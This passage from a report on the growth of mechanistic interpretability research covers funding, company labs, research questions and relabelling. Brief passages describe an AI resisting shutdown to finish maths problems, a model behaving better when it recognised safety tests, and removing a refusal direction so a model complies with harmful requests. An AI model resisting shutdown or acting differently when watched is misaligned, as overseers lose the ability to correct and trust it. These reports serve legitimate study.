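Smith and colleagues said that this result alone would not have changed their plans. They also cited other researchers' failures to beat simple methods. Kantamneni and colleagues, for example, had found that the apparent advantages of sparse autoencoders disappeared when they compared them with stronger methods. Rajamanoharan and Nanda, who were on Smith's team, also co-wrote that paper. The team still considered sparse autoencoders useful for exploring unexplained behaviour, but no longer expected them to transform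 the field, and speculated that interpretability researchers had "somewhat over invested" in them.

Nanda's doubts went beyond this method. According to his MATS profile, he had been growing more pessimistic about ambitious interpretability since mid-2024. Robert Wiblin introduced a September 2025 interview with Nanda by saying that Nanda considered the field's most ambitious vision probably dead.

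Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* described the team's new approach. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk dated 1 December, Nanda (2025) said he had published the paper the day before. The team would choose problems that mattered for making advanced AI safe and measure its progress on concrete tasks, instead of trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. It would try the simplest methods first, even if they did not involve the model's internals. The team said it changed direction mainly because ambitious work, including its own, had made disappointing progress and because newer models behaved in ways that were more worth investigating.

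Its main example was Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had shown no misbehaviour in standard safety tests, partly because it recognised that they were tests. Anthropic's researchers found a direction in the model's activations that represented this recognition. When they subtracted it, the model misbehaved about 8% of the time. They had found the direction by comparing activations on a single pair of prompts, and it worked at least as well as anything they got from sparse autoencoders.

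### Why submissions kept rising

DeepMind's change of direction offers a rough test of laboratory influence. If outsiders had been writing papers mainly because DeepMind and Anthropic were enthusiastic about sparse autoencoders, submissions should have fallen some time after DeepMind became less enthusiastic. Instead, submissions had more than doubled by August 2025, five months after the first announcement, and more than doubled again by May 2026.

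Delay could explain the growth in 2025, since many authors would have started their projects before March. It is a poor explanation for 2026, because that year's deadline was more than 13 months after the first announcement and a short workshop paper often takes only a few months.

Continued support from the companies is a better explanation. DeepMind changed its research topics but kept its team, which went on supervising scholars, and Anthropic was expanding its own interpretability work, so this period doesn't show what happens when laboratory money disappears. The new approach may even have made it easier for outsiders to contribute. DeepMind's team called on others to join it, and pointed out that simple methods need less computing power. Outsiders can do research on an ordinary budget like that of Arcuschin and Constantin Venhoff, who compared a model trained to reason with the model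 it came from in a project the team supervised. The older model could already reconsider its answers fairly well, but it was bad at judging when to do so.

Outsiders kept studying sparse autoencoders after DeepMind had mostly stopped, which is some evidence that the field also had momentum of its own. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, February 2026) reported that the method recovered only 9% of the known features in artificial data. Lamsiyah and colleagues' survey includes a benchmark of ways to make a model answer in a chosen language, in which a simple direction in the raw activations scored 84.5 and sparse autoencoders scored 42.3. These papers are not independent of DeepMind, though, because they partly follow up doubts that its team helped to spread.

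DeepMind's team still influenced what people discussed. Lee and Arcuschin Moreno designed the 2026 workshop's programme around the debate between pragmatic and ambitious approaches.

Counting the sparse autoencoder papers at each edition of the workshop would test this much more precisely. If their share fell sharply between 2025 and 2026 while total submissions rose, the companies would seem to affect which topics researchers choose more than how many researchers there are. If the share held steady, even the companies' influence over topics would look weaker than the burst of 2024 suggests.

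### Whether company money is safety money

Whether this supports the funding explanation depends partly on whether company research budgets count as safety funding. Amodei says he and his co-founders made interpretability central to Anthropic from the start, and his main argument for it is the danger of deploying powerful systems that nobody understands. DeepMind's team likewise says its main priority is making sure that artificial general intelligence goes well.

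But even a company with no concern about catastrophe could have good reasons to understand its products. In the same essay, Amodei wrote that Anthropic would try to gain a commercial advantage from interpretability, especially in industries where customers need explanations. Mortgage lenders, for example, must by law be able to explain some of their decisions. He told competitors to invest more in interpretability if they did not want Anthropic to get ahead. He also expected it to help scientists learn from models that predict the structure of proteins.

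The companies' interpretability spending is more usefully classified by what they would have spent without safety concerns than by their stated motives. Some spending would surely have remained, since Olah began his research on vision models at Google, before Anthropic existed. Anthropic itself is harder to imagine without those concerns, so most of its early interpretability budget probably counts as safety funding. DeepMind and OpenAI are less clear, because both are large research organisations that might have studied their models' internals anyway.

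The companies' decision to publish matters as much as their decision to do the research, because outsiders would have gained little from unpublished methods. A company that wanted only a commercial advantage would have good reason to keep its best methods secret. A wish to make AI safer or to advance science explains the openness more easily, although publishing also attracts recruits.

For a donor, company spending is a separate matter, even if all of it counts as safety funding, because a philanthropic grant does not enlarge Anthropic's research budget. If Anthropic's papers caused the surge, it would provide little evidence about what another $1 million in grants could achieve. The clearest link between grants and company research is people like Cunningham and Conmy, whom donors supported before they worked with the companies.

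## Research questions that language models raised

Language models raised at least four research questions that earlier networks had raised weakly or not at all: how a model learns from examples in its prompt, where it stores facts, what makes it refuse a request, and whether the reasoning it writes down reflects the computation behind its answer. If people without safety money were the first to study these questions, or were close to studying them, much of the field would probably have grown without that money. Work on all four has received safety support, but the work on facts received it only after the main result.

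### Learning from examples in the prompt

Developers trained GPT-2 (2019) and GPT-3 (2020) only to predict text. Yet GPT-3 could translate or do simple arithmetic after a prompt containing a few examples, with no change to its weights, and GPT-2 had shown a weaker form of the same ability. Companies could therefore use one model for many tasks, which gave them a commercial reason to care how it worked.

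"In-context Learning and Induction Heads", by Olsson and colleagues, gave an early and detailed answer to how language models learn from context. The researchers measured this ability by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. Across 34 models, most of the ability appeared during a short period early in training, when induction heads also formed. Single-layer models, which cannot form these heads, showed no such sudden improvement. When the researchers changed the architecture to shift when the heads could form, the timing of the improvement shifted too.

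"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" lists Anthropic as the only affiliation for its 26 authors, so this was company research. It also gives a safety reason for the work, which is that models that learn from their prompts are harder to predict after a long prompt. By 2019, academics had already described individual attention heads that behave predictably. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, the new step was to explain how a pair of heads works together. University researchers might well have taken that step without Anthropic, though perhaps not as soon.

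### Where a model stores facts

A GPT model completes "Megan Rapinoe plays the sport of" with "soccer". In *Locating and Editing Factual Knowledge in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) looked for the part of the network that supplies the answer.

The researchers ran each statement through the model twice. On the second run, they added noise to the numbers representing the subject's name, which made the model get the answer wrong. They then restored the model's internal states to their original values, one at a time, and recorded which ones brought back the right answer. Averaged over 1,000 statements, the effect was strongest in two places. One, as expected, was just before the prediction. The other was at the last token of the subject's name, in the middle layers, where most of the effect came from the MLP modules, which process each position in the text separately. The researchers hypothesized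 that these modules look up what the model has learned about the subject, and that attention heads in later layers carry the result to the position where the model makes its prediction.

If that is right, changing the weights of one such module should change a fact. The researchers treated the module's output matrix $W$ as a memory that returns a value (what the model recalls) for each key (a representation of the subject). To insert a new fact, they worked out a key $k_*$ for the subject and a value $v_*$ for the new answer, and solved

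$$\text{minimise } \lVert \hat{W}K - V \rVert \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat{W}k_* = v_*$$

Here $K$ and $V$ contain the existing keys and values. The new matrix $\hat{W}$ must return the new answer for this subject while changing the other memories as little as possible.

They used this method, called ROME, to make GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. When they asked for directions to the tower from Berlin, the model's output included a train to Rome. They also inserted 7,500 false facts, one at a time, into the smaller GPT-2 XL. The edited model gave the new answer a higher probability than the true one for 99.9% of the inserted statements and 88.6% of paraphrases. On questions about similar subjects, which the edit should not have affected, it still gave the true answer the higher probability 74.1% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing.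 Ordinary retraining did about as well on paraphrases, but the figure for similar subjects fell to 40.4%.

This did not settle the question, and by 2024 the organisers of the ICML Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop were citing several studies in which such edits had unintended side effects, and asking for better methods.

The acknowledgements in the paper by Meng and colleagues changed between versions. The first version, from February 2022, already contains the tracing experiments, the editing method and the test set, but does not mention Open Philanthropy. It thanks three researchers for financial support among other help. It credits DARPA, the US military's research agency, with supporting Kevin Meng, and the Israel Science Foundation and two fellowships with supporting Yonatan Belinkov. Good Ventures lists Bau and Belinkov among the recipients of grants two months later, and a later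 version of the paper adds an AI alignment grant from Open Philanthropy to the other funders.

The grant did not cause the main result, though it may have paid for revisions and for the papers that followed. A tally of acknowledgements in final versions would still count this paper as safety-funded. The same mistake, crediting a grant with work it did not cause, is possible whenever a funder picks people whose research is already going well. One of the two DARPA programmes was for explainable AI, so a funder with no particular connection to catastrophic risk was already paying for such work.

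The question also followed from existing research. Other academics had spent three years studying what facts language models could recall, and in 2021 Mor Geva and colleagues had described MLP layers as key-value memories. Of the four questions, this is the one that researchers would most clearly have taken up without safety funding.

### Refusal and written reasoning

Refusal became something to explain only when companies trained chat models to turn down harmful requests. GPT-2 simply continued whatever text it was given.

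In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Andy Arditi and colleagues raised the question of how refusal works inside a language model. They found a direction in the model's activations that affects refusal. Removing it made the model comply with harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones.

Arditi did this work through MATS, so safety philanthropy helped pay for it. But the work seems unlikely to have been delayed for long without that support. Companies had reasons to study refusal, as did people trying to get around their safeguards, and the method is simple. It also has academic precursors. In 2013, the discovery that adding and subtracting word vectors could solve analogies excited NLP researchers, and Saphra and Wiegreffe trace later methods of steering models with vectors partly to that work.

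Researchers are still publishing papers on the question. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 sets of refusals and found a different direction for each. Refusals on safety grounds resembled one another more than they resembled refusals of requests that were too vague or beyond the model's abilities. Yet steering with any of the directions produced much the same trade-off, in which the model refused more of the requests it should refuse but also more of those it should answer.

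Many language models now write out a series of steps before they answer, which raises the question of whether those steps show how the model reached its answer, as readers can easily assume. Suppose a model writes that 17 × 6 is 102, then adds 5 and answers 107. A researcher can change the 102 to 112 and let the model continue. An answer of 117 would suggest that the model relies on the written step, while an answer of 107 would suggest that it gets the result some other way. Researchers can run this test without access to the model's internals, but they need that access to find out what the other way is. The question hardly arose for older models that produced only a label or a single word, because they wrote no steps to compare with the computation.

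AI laboratories have helped with some of the research on reasoning models, including Arcuschin and Venhoff's project with DeepMind's team. But whether to believe a chatbot's explanation also matters to ordinary users and to the company selling the chatbot.

### What made the questions tractable

Plenty of interesting questions attract few researchers because nobody can see how to make progress on them. These were unusually easy to start on.

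Meng and colleagues could read and alter the internals of GPT-2 XL and GPT-J because anyone could download the weights. People using GPT-3 through OpenAI's service could do neither. In 2024, the first workshop's call for papers recommended families of open models, such as Pythia, and free software for examining them.

Nearly all of these models are also transformers, so a method that works on one usually works on the next with small changes. Earlier researchers had divided their efforts between recurrent networks for language and convolutional networks for images. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (April 2024) tried the methods on a language model that is not a transformer. Mamba has a different internal layout, so the researchers had to try ROME on several of its matrices and compare the results with those for a Pythia transformer of similar size. ROME could be applied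 to Mamba because it treats a matrix as a memory, and in principle any matrix can serve as one.

The greatest advantage is that researchers can intervene on any activation. A student with a downloaded model can set an activation to an exact value and rerun the same input thousands of times in an afternoon, whereas a neuroscientist cannot set one cell in a person's brain to an exact value and have the person think the same thought again. Activation patching, which copies an activation from one run of a model into another, predates the first safety grants for interpretability. Saphra and Wiegreffe credit its first use on neural networks to two academic papers from 2020, one of which looked for neurons that contribute to gender bias. Nanda's popular guide to the field instead attributed the technique to Meng and colleagues.

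People with safety support helped make the research tractable. The 2024 organisers singled out TransformerLens, a free software package by Nanda and Joseph Bloom, as a help to newcomers getting started. Without it, students would have written more of their own code or used one of the other packages on the organisers' list, so some projects would have taken longer and some beginners would have given up.

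Open weights are less useful when a model is too large for a university's computers. The NSF-funded National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) is meant to address this problem. Northeastern University's *National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) to advance the science of AI* argues that the project is needed because machine learning now works far better than scientists can explain.

### NLP interpretability before safety grants

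The best historical evidence that research questions drove the surge comes from before Open Philanthropy's 2021 call. In 2016, according to Saphra and Wiegreffe, NLP researchers began publishing focused analyses of how neural networks represent grammar. Most of these networks were recurrent, which means they process text one word at a time.

A typical study used a probe, a small classifier trained on a model's internal states to predict something such as each word's part of speech. If the probe succeeds, the states must contain that information. Using probes and other methods, researchers found that lower layers tend to represent local features of a sentence, and that some neurons and attention heads respond to sentiment or syntax. They also found that badly designed probes appeared to extract more from random vectors than from the representations a model had learned, which suggested that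 the probes were learning the task themselves. People now argue about whether sparse autoencoders have much the same problem.

The field grew quickly by academic standards. Many of these researchers had struggled to find an audience, but the first BlackboxNLP workshop, in 2018, was one of the most popular at any conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). In 2020 the ACL added a track for interpretability and analysis to its main conference. Belinkov wrote in 2023 that BlackboxNLP had been the largest NLP workshop for several years.

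Given the dates, it is very hard to credit safety philanthropy with any of this growth. Saphra and Wiegreffe connect it to transformers, which soon outperformed other networks on standard language tasks and made many people want to know how they worked. Researchers came after a new kind of model raised questions, as the research-question explanation predicts.

Interest in these research questions may not explain the size of the later surge. BlackboxNLP's proceedings have stayed at a few dozen papers a year, so that interest could support a healthy subfield without producing anything like 801 submissions. But this comparison may understate growth in the older field, because after 2020 an NLP researcher with a good interpretability paper could send it to the ACL's main conference, which counts for more in an academic career than a workshop. A count of papers in the ACL's interpretability track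 from 2020 to 2026 would show whether the subject was growing there while the workshop's proceedings stayed flat.

### Why growth went to a new community

Saphra and Wiegreffe wrote in 2024, citing a 2023 survey, that the mechanistic interpretability community accounted for much of the growth in interpretability research. If the questions that language models raised were enough to explain that growth, one would expect the newcomers to have joined the older field, which already had the methods, a popular workshop and a conference track.

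Many members of that community came from outside NLP, and some from outside machine learning. Arguments that language models posed an existential risk had often drawn them in. Until mid-2023 they shared most of their research on blogs, forums and chat servers or at invitation-only workshops. A timeline in a talk by Saphra and Wiegreffe dates the first academic conference papers presented as mechanistic interpretability to 2023. Members of the community rarely went to ACL conferences or BlackboxNLP, even after Belinkov publicly invited them to submit and BlackboxNLP held a panel to bring the groups together.

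One reply is that machine learning as a whole turned to language. In 2020 its main conferences were still largely about images. Saphra found that over three times as many ICML papers that year referred to the leading computer-vision conference as to any ACL conference. After GPT-3, and especially after ChatGPT, many machine learning researchers switched to language models. They already sent their papers to ICML and NeurIPS, so they had little reason to start attending ACL conferences. The ACL also restricted the posting of preprints, which put some people off until it lifted the restrictions. On this account, a new workshop at ICML filled up because many researchers working on language models already went there.

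Another reply is that a new workshop with "mechanistic interpretability" in its title gives researchers a reason to use that term for papers that fit it.

Both replies are plausible, but they explain where the papers went better than why there were so many. They also leave out the people who came from outside machine learning because they were worried about AI. The research-question explanation has trouble accounting for them, since curiosity about language models may not have been enough to draw them in.

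They don't straightforwardly support the funding explanation either. Someone could read an argument on a forum, become alarmed and spend evenings experimenting on GPT-2 without a grant. Concern about safety could therefore have enlarged the field even without safety funding. In practice the two are hard to separate, because money helps to spread the concern. Saphra and Wiegreffe mention student societies at elite universities that discuss existential risk and mechanistic interpretability over free meals, which require funding.

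The two communities were never completely separate. Meng and colleagues built on Geva's work on MLP layers, and Geva co-organised the 2024 workshop, where Saphra was a panellist.

### Whether topics follow models or funders

If new language models prompted the field's research questions, its topics should change soon after new models or abilities appear, whereas if funders did, topics should follow their calls for proposals. The founding papers fit the first pattern better. Meng and colleagues published within a year of GPT-J's release, and research on refusal needed chat models that refused requests. The Mamba study came out about four months after Mamba itself, too soon for a funder to have called for proposals and paid someone to do the work.

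The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop's calls for papers are less useful for explaining why authors chose their topics, because the calls are so broad. The 2026 call, for example, covered all aspects of the subject, including tools, applications, evaluations and theory. A paper could have met this description whether its authors were responding to new models, funders' wishes or neither.

Lee and Arcuschin Moreno designed the 2026 programme around the debate between pragmatic and ambitious research. Researchers were raising this issue before Open Philanthropy marked practical applications as a favourite area in its 2025 call, and before DeepMind's team declared itself pragmatic later that year. The 2024 call from the ICML Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop included questions about where interpretability beats simpler methods in a fair comparison, and whether it could help with jailbreaks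 and hallucinations. Open Philanthropy's call may therefore have reflected researchers' doubts. Nanda helped to organise the 2024 workshop and later led DeepMind's change of direction, so one researcher's influence may explain part of the pattern.

Some topics don't help us tell the explanations apart. Open Philanthropy funded the Harvard group's research on how language models represent their users, but nobody would have thought to ask that question about an image classifier.

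BlackboxNLP is more informative because it depends less on safety donors. The *Proceedings of the 8th BlackboxNLP Workshop*, from 2025, include a paper by Hawon Jeong and colleagues on the biases of language models that grade other models' writing, a job that did not exist a few years earlier. Another study in the volume identifies attention heads that push a model towards reading a phrase as an instrument rather than a description. In "she hit the man with the umbrella", for example, the umbrella could be her weapon or something he was carrying. Scaling a single head shifted the balance between the two readings. Apart from its linguistic subject, this could have been a paper at the newer workshop. The similar topics and methods at both venues suggest that language models shaped what people studied in each.

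Some of the newer community's questions, though, did not come from language models. The 2024 organisers also listed work on grokking, where a small network suddenly learns a general rule long after it has memorised its training examples, and one of the papers they honoured studied models trained on board games. These questions cannot have come directly from GPT-3 or ChatGPT, although those models may have made more people curious about neural networks.

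The research questions also don't easily explain the timing of the largest increase. Researchers had raised the questions about prompts and facts by early 2022 and the question about refusal by mid-2024, while the largest jump in submissions came between August 2025 and May 2026. Old questions can keep attracting people for years, but they would explain a jump that late only if interest took time to spread. Otherwise, the explanation must include newer questions, such as those about reasoning models.

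Sorting the accepted papers by the model and behaviour they study would help show whether new research questions caused the increase. If many of the 2026 papers examine models or abilities that did not exist at the previous deadline, new questions probably attracted their authors. If most apply familiar methods to GPT-2 and other old models, the increase more likely came from people who had only recently become able to do such work, through a training programme, a tutorial or a coding agent.

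## Researchers' own accounts and the change of label

Saphra and Wiegreffe's *Mechanistic?* gives the fullest explanation that interpretability researchers have offered for their field's growth. It connects the field's popularity with the money and social networks of AI safety, and gives reasons to think that part of the growth was a change in what researchers called their work.

### Two communities and one name

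Saphra and Wiegreffe describe two groups that studied language models in parallel. The newer group, the mechanistic interpretability community, recruited largely through AI-safety networks, so many of its members did not know the older NLP work. Some academics complained about this publicly. In 2023, Belinkov said that one new paper had failed to engage with five years of research on its topics, and Jacob Andreas joked that it was the time of year "when we reinvent probing again".

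Still, the newer community had energy and resources, and many of the academics began to call their own research mechanistic. Saphra and Wiegreffe explain, half-jokingly, that students need advisers, funders need people to give grants to, and there is free pizza.

They back this up in footnotes. For the students, they quote Sasha Rush, a professor at Cornell Tech, who asked people about to start doctorates which area excited them most and overwhelmingly heard mechanistic interpretability. For the grants, they cite the records of Open Philanthropy, the Long-Term Future Fund and the Future of Life Institute. Other footnotes cover the student societies' free meals and the role of MATS in bringing in newcomers.

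This evidence shows that safety money reached the field and that some newcomers arrived through a safety programme, but it does not show how many papers resulted. Saphra and Wiegreffe credit the newer community with the field's popularity, but that does not mean they credit its grants.

The two authors presented the paper at BlackboxNLP, the older community's workshop, and Saphra had been publishing on the internals of language models since at least 2019. Academics in that position gain little by crediting a rival group with the subject's success, which makes their concession more believable. However, they might also be quicker than others to attribute that success to money and free meals.

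### Four meanings of "mechanistic"

Saphra and Wiegreffe distinguish four ways in which researchers use the term:

- **Narrow technical.** The research identifies causal mechanisms inside the network that explain how it gets from input to output.
- **Broad technical.** The research describes a model's internals in any way, including its activations or weights.
- **Narrow cultural.** The research comes from the mechanistic interpretability community, whatever its method.
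- **Broad cultural.** The research is about interpretability of any kind, especially of language models.

Olah chose the term "mechanistic interpretability" partly to win over sceptics. Shortly before Olah left Google, a senior colleague who had lost faith in saliency maps told him that all interpretability was "bullshit". Olah wanted such people to realise that he was doing something different and give it a second look. By 2024 he thought the term had come to cover a variety of other things.

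In his 2022 guide to mechanistic interpretability, Nanda wrote that the field "feels distinct" and pointed to its culture and research taste, rather than defining it strictly by method. He counted activation patching as mechanistic, but not the paper by Meng and colleagues that he credited with the technique.

The same piece of research can therefore count or not count, as these four examples illustrate:

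| Research | Narrow technical | Broad technical | Narrow cultural | Broad cultural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads (Olsson and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Locating and editing facts (Meng and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | No, in Nanda's guide | Yes |
| A probe for parts of speech, by NLP academics | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| DeepMind's study of resistance to shutdown | No | No | Yes | Yes |

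The last example comes from Nanda's 2025 interview with Wiblin. Another organisation had found that models solving a set of maths problems would sometimes stop a script from shutting them down. Senthooran Rajamanoharan, on Nanda's team, read a model's written reasoning and found that it treated being shut down as a failure to finish the problems. When the researchers told the model that allowing the shutdown mattered more than the task, the resistance disappeared. They didn't need to examine activations, so the study meets neither technical definition, although one of the field's best-known teams did it.

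Some researchers want a stricter definition than any of these, one that requires an explanation to cover the whole path from input to output. Even induction heads would not meet it, because they are only one component of that path.

### How a new name raises the count

The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop has always accepted work outside the narrow technical definition. In 2024 the ICML workshop welcomed any paper whose authors argued convincingly that it moved the field forward. In his announcement, Nanda welcomed work that was not "traditional" mechanistic interpretability. The 2025 call invited anything that improves our ability to understand networks from their internal states, which is close to the broad technical definition.

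A probing study by NLP academics was therefore probably eligible from the start, but whether its authors thought the workshop was for them could change between editions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that researchers write 1,000 eligible papers a year. If the share they consider mechanistic and submit rises from 10% to 30%, submissions go from 100 to 300 without any additional research. If the number of eligible papers also doubles, submissions reach 600. Even moderate relabelling could matter because it multiplies any real growth.

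The name has certainly spread. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) acknowledges the narrower cultural meaning but adopts a broader one that includes earlier work in NLP and computer vision. Rott Shaham and colleagues organised a workshop in 2025 that applied the term to image models, where Olah had first used it. *Why mechanistic?* (2025), a post on a personal blog, describes the interpretability of language models as "rebranded" and says that similar work was already going on almost entirely within academia. But the post recommends Saphra and Wiegreffe's paper, so its account is probably not independent of theirs.

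Keyword counts are a poor guide to how much of the growth is relabelling. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) searched Web of Science, a database of academic publications, for "mechanistic interpretability" and found 3 publications in 2022, 9 in 2023 and 23 in 2024. It links the growth in publications since 2020 to the introduction of the term. A search for the term would almost inevitably show this, whether the research was new or an existing line of work had adopted a new keyword. The database also misses most of the field, since the first workshop alone accepted 93 papers in 2024.

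A better test is whether older topics shrank as this one grew. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026), a study of which subjects are growing in AI, counted 100 papers on mechanistic interpretability at three venues in 2025, after 3.7-fold growth. It found that no similar topic had declined to compensate. This counts against relabelling as the explanation for most of the rise, because relabelling on that scale should have caused a visible decline in other topics.

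It does not rule out a smaller effect, because almost every topic in machine learning was growing. ICML's submissions rose by 25% between 2024 and 2025. If work on an older topic grew at that rate and a fifth of the papers used the new name, the topic would still have had as many papers under its old name as the year before.

The publication records of the workshop's senior authors would be better evidence of whether existing research was relabelled. The rise in first authors, most of them new to the workshop, does not rule out relabelling, because first authors are often students. A laboratory that has studied attention heads since 2019 could submit a new student's paper each year under the new name. Relabelling is a less likely explanation for the single-author papers, since established academics usually publish with their students.

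### Relabelling for money and relabelling for fashion

Whether relabelling supports the funding explanation depends on why people do it. A professor who has studied the internals of language models for years might read a call for proposals that names mechanistic interpretability, describe her next project that way, win the grant and send the paper to the workshop. Safety money would have caused the submission, though she would have done the same study anyway. Such a case supports only a weak form of the funding explanation, in which money raised the number of workshop papers without adding research.

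Suppose instead that the researcher never applies for a safety grant, but notices that her best PhD applicants keep asking about mechanistic interpretability. She puts the term in the title of her next paper to attract them. The count of mechanistic interpretability papers rises in the same way, but because of fashion rather than funding.

Funding may also have helped create the fashion. Students might ask about the subject because they learned it from a grant-funded tutorial, or because they know someone who did MATS. Rush wrote that he was not sure how the enthusiasm came about.

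The little direct evidence favours fashion as the explanation. Nanda remarked in 2024 that a number of people who did not seem to identify with effective altruism, the movement behind much of safety philanthropy, now called their own work mechanistic interpretability. He was pleased that the field was growing outside the movement. But people can take a movement's money without joining it, as the university recipients of Open Philanthropy's 2022 grants may have done. It would help to compare when each academic first used the term with when they first applied for a safety grant. Cases where academics adopted the term without ever applying would give some idea of how far it could spread through fashion without direct funding.

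A new name can also lead to new research. Saphra and Wiegreffe note that the newer community's work on circuits has inspired NLP researchers. A researcher who adopts the term to attract students may end up supervising kinds of projects she would not otherwise have considered.

### Why people say they entered the field

Nanda called the first ICML workshop a lagging indicator of the field's growing legitimacy as an academic subject. That legitimacy could have come from the quality of the research, years of support for it, or both.

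Legitimacy also matters as a cause, because it affects which topics students can risk working on. People in the safety community used to complain that mechanistic work was hard to publish and that a good supervisor might reasonably steer a doctoral student away from it. A workshop at a leading conference gives supervisors less reason to do so. Some students who were already interested could therefore have entered the field without a new grant or a new research question.

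By July 2025, Nanda thought mechanistic interpretability was probably too popular compared with other safety research. He told Wiblin that it was "a bit of a nerd snipe", meaning a puzzle that technically minded people find hard to resist. He also thought it had better teaching materials than newer areas of safety and needed less computing power than most machine-learning research. Its appeal as a puzzle and its low computing needs are features of the research itself. The teaching materials partly support the funding explanation, since safety programmes and their mentors produced some of the best-known ones.

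In the same interview, he described his latest MATS cohort as notably more productive than earlier ones. He guessed that language models had become good enough to speed up the scholars' work, and thought they helped newcomers more than experts. Nanda's account therefore includes AI assistance as well as teaching and curiosity, but he did not say how much each had contributed.

Other accounts from 2025 and 2026 also describe a field with no shortage of recruits. At the Actionable Interpretability Workshop in 2025, someone asked the panel how to get researchers from other fields interested in interpretability, since many of them doubted it was useful. According to an attendee's account, *Is interpretability for control or for science*, one panellist replied, not very seriously, that there was no need to convince anyone to join. In their proposal for the 2026 workshop, Lee and Arcuschin Moreno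 appealed to curiosity, writing that anyone who has trained or used a neural network has probably wondered how it works. However, they had good reason to choose a motive with broad appeal, because they were trying to persuade a general machine-learning conference.

*Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* gives the clearest outside statement of the research-question explanation. It argues that language models themselves create the demand for interpretability, because the pressure to understand them grows as companies use larger models in settings such as medicine and legal reasoning. It forecasts perhaps 300 to 500 papers a year by 2027. But this is an interpretation of the trend, and a count of papers by topic would look the same if grants had paid for all of them.

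Critics within the safety community suggest less flattering motives. In *A Rocket–Interpretability Analogy*, the pseudonymous plex (2024) thought that interpretability was coming to dominate alignment research partly because people copy those who are visibly doing well, and that interpretability researchers had money, confidence and a growing group of colleagues, while people working on more philosophical approaches often had none of these. In the discussion that followed, one participant was confident that some young researchers chose the subject because it would also qualify them for well-paid engineering jobs. Another asked whether people who already liked engineering might instead be drifting towards the kind of safety research that suited them.

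A career motive does not fit neatly under either main explanation. If people want a job on a company's interpretability team, safety-motivated spending may be part of the cause. If they want an ordinary engineering job, the attraction comes from the wider AI boom and would exist without safety money.

Some safety researchers have explicitly discussed support for the field as a subsidy. In the dialogue *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, one of them compared it to industrial policy, in which a government supports an industry that looks promising but cannot yet compete. The comparison implies that less of the research would happen without support. But the speaker was discussing whether such a subsidy made sense, and had no measurement of any subsidy's effects.

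### What insiders can and cannot know

Researchers are good sources on their own motives and networks. They know what first interested them, who taught them and who paid them, and a supervisor knows why she changed the wording of a grant application. Publication databases rarely record these details.

These researchers are much less able to judge what would have happened otherwise. Nanda meets the people who applied to work with him, but not those who would have found the subject through a university course if he had never written a tutorial. Saphra and Wiegreffe could see their colleagues adopt a new term, but not how many papers those colleagues would have sent to the workshop without it.

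Researchers also tend to give respectable motives for their work. Few say they chose a topic for the salary, so accounts of career motives come mostly from critics describing others.

### The predicted departures

Saphra and Wiegreffe ended by suggesting that the alignment community might one day turn away from mechanistic interpretability, as some of its members already questioned the subject's value. If that happened, they thought, many researchers might leave the field and some of its generous resources could disappear, while other researchers would carry on out of scientific curiosity.

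Opinion did cool. Tan (2024), in *Why I'm Moving from Mechanistic to Prosaic Interpretability*, explained that he cared about high-level questions, such as what a model's goals are, more than about how it stores a particular fact. In 2025, DeepMind's team moved away from sparse autoencoders and then from ambitious reverse engineering. That May, AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) argued that years of effort had failed because the field rested on a flawed assumption, and reported that debate among experts had intensified. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* tells a similar story about mood. In its telling, tens of millions of dollars went into the field while spirits were high, and by 2024–25 everyone was "back to feeling confused and miserable". (The figure is well above the roughly $12 million in grants identified earlier, so it presumably includes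 company spending.)

The predicted loss of people and money has not happened, at least not on a scale large enough to see in the workshop's figures. Submissions kept rising, Open Philanthropy's 2025 call still included interpretability, and Anthropic was still expanding its research.

Some departures would not show up in the count, because the word "mechanistic" is now used loosely enough that people can abandon the original project and stay in the workshop. Tan was leaving for more empirical work that he still called interpretability, and he could probably keep submitting to the workshop because its scope is broad. DeepMind's researchers changed their methods but remained in the field.

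The field evidently no longer needed the approval of all safety researchers, but it kept most of their funding. Part of the prediction was a large withdrawal of support, which would test the funding explanation but has not happened.

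## Studies of whether grants change what scientists work on

Grant records and MATS surveys show what people did with support, but not what similar people did without it. Economists have made that comparison in biomedicine, where the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) keeps records of both funded and rejected applicants. They found that it takes a lot of money to get an established scientist to change topics, and that a large grant adds few papers. Money could have a much larger effect on students who write short papers about small language models, though some of the reasons to expect this also make it more likely that they would have written those papers anyway.

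### The price of a change of topic

*The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) examines how much money it takes to get scientists to change what they work on. It studies targeted calls from the NIH, where scientists usually propose their own projects. Each call set aside roughly $2–3 million for a fairly narrow topic, such as treatments for opioid abuse or brain tumours in children. Open Philanthropy issued a similar targeted call for alignment research in 2021.

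Myers worked this out from who applied. Suppose one scientist already studies brain tumours in adults and another studies the liver. A $2 million call for research on children's brain tumours attracts only the first, but a similar $6 million call attracts both. The extra $4 million is enough to make the larger change of topic worthwhile for the liver scientist. Myers combined many such decisions in a statistical model that also accounted for how many competitors each scientist could expect.

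The model needs a measure of how far a scientist would have to move. Myers used an algorithm that scores the similarity of two documents, $a$ and $b$, by the topics they share:

$$\text{Sim}(a,b) = \sum_j w_{j,a}\, w_{j,b}$$

Here $w_{j,a}$ is the weight of topic $j$ in document $a$. The weight is higher if the document mentions the topic often and if few other documents mention it. Two papers about Zika virus therefore score as more similar than two papers whose only shared topic is cells. Myers compared each scientist's earlier publications with the text of the call.

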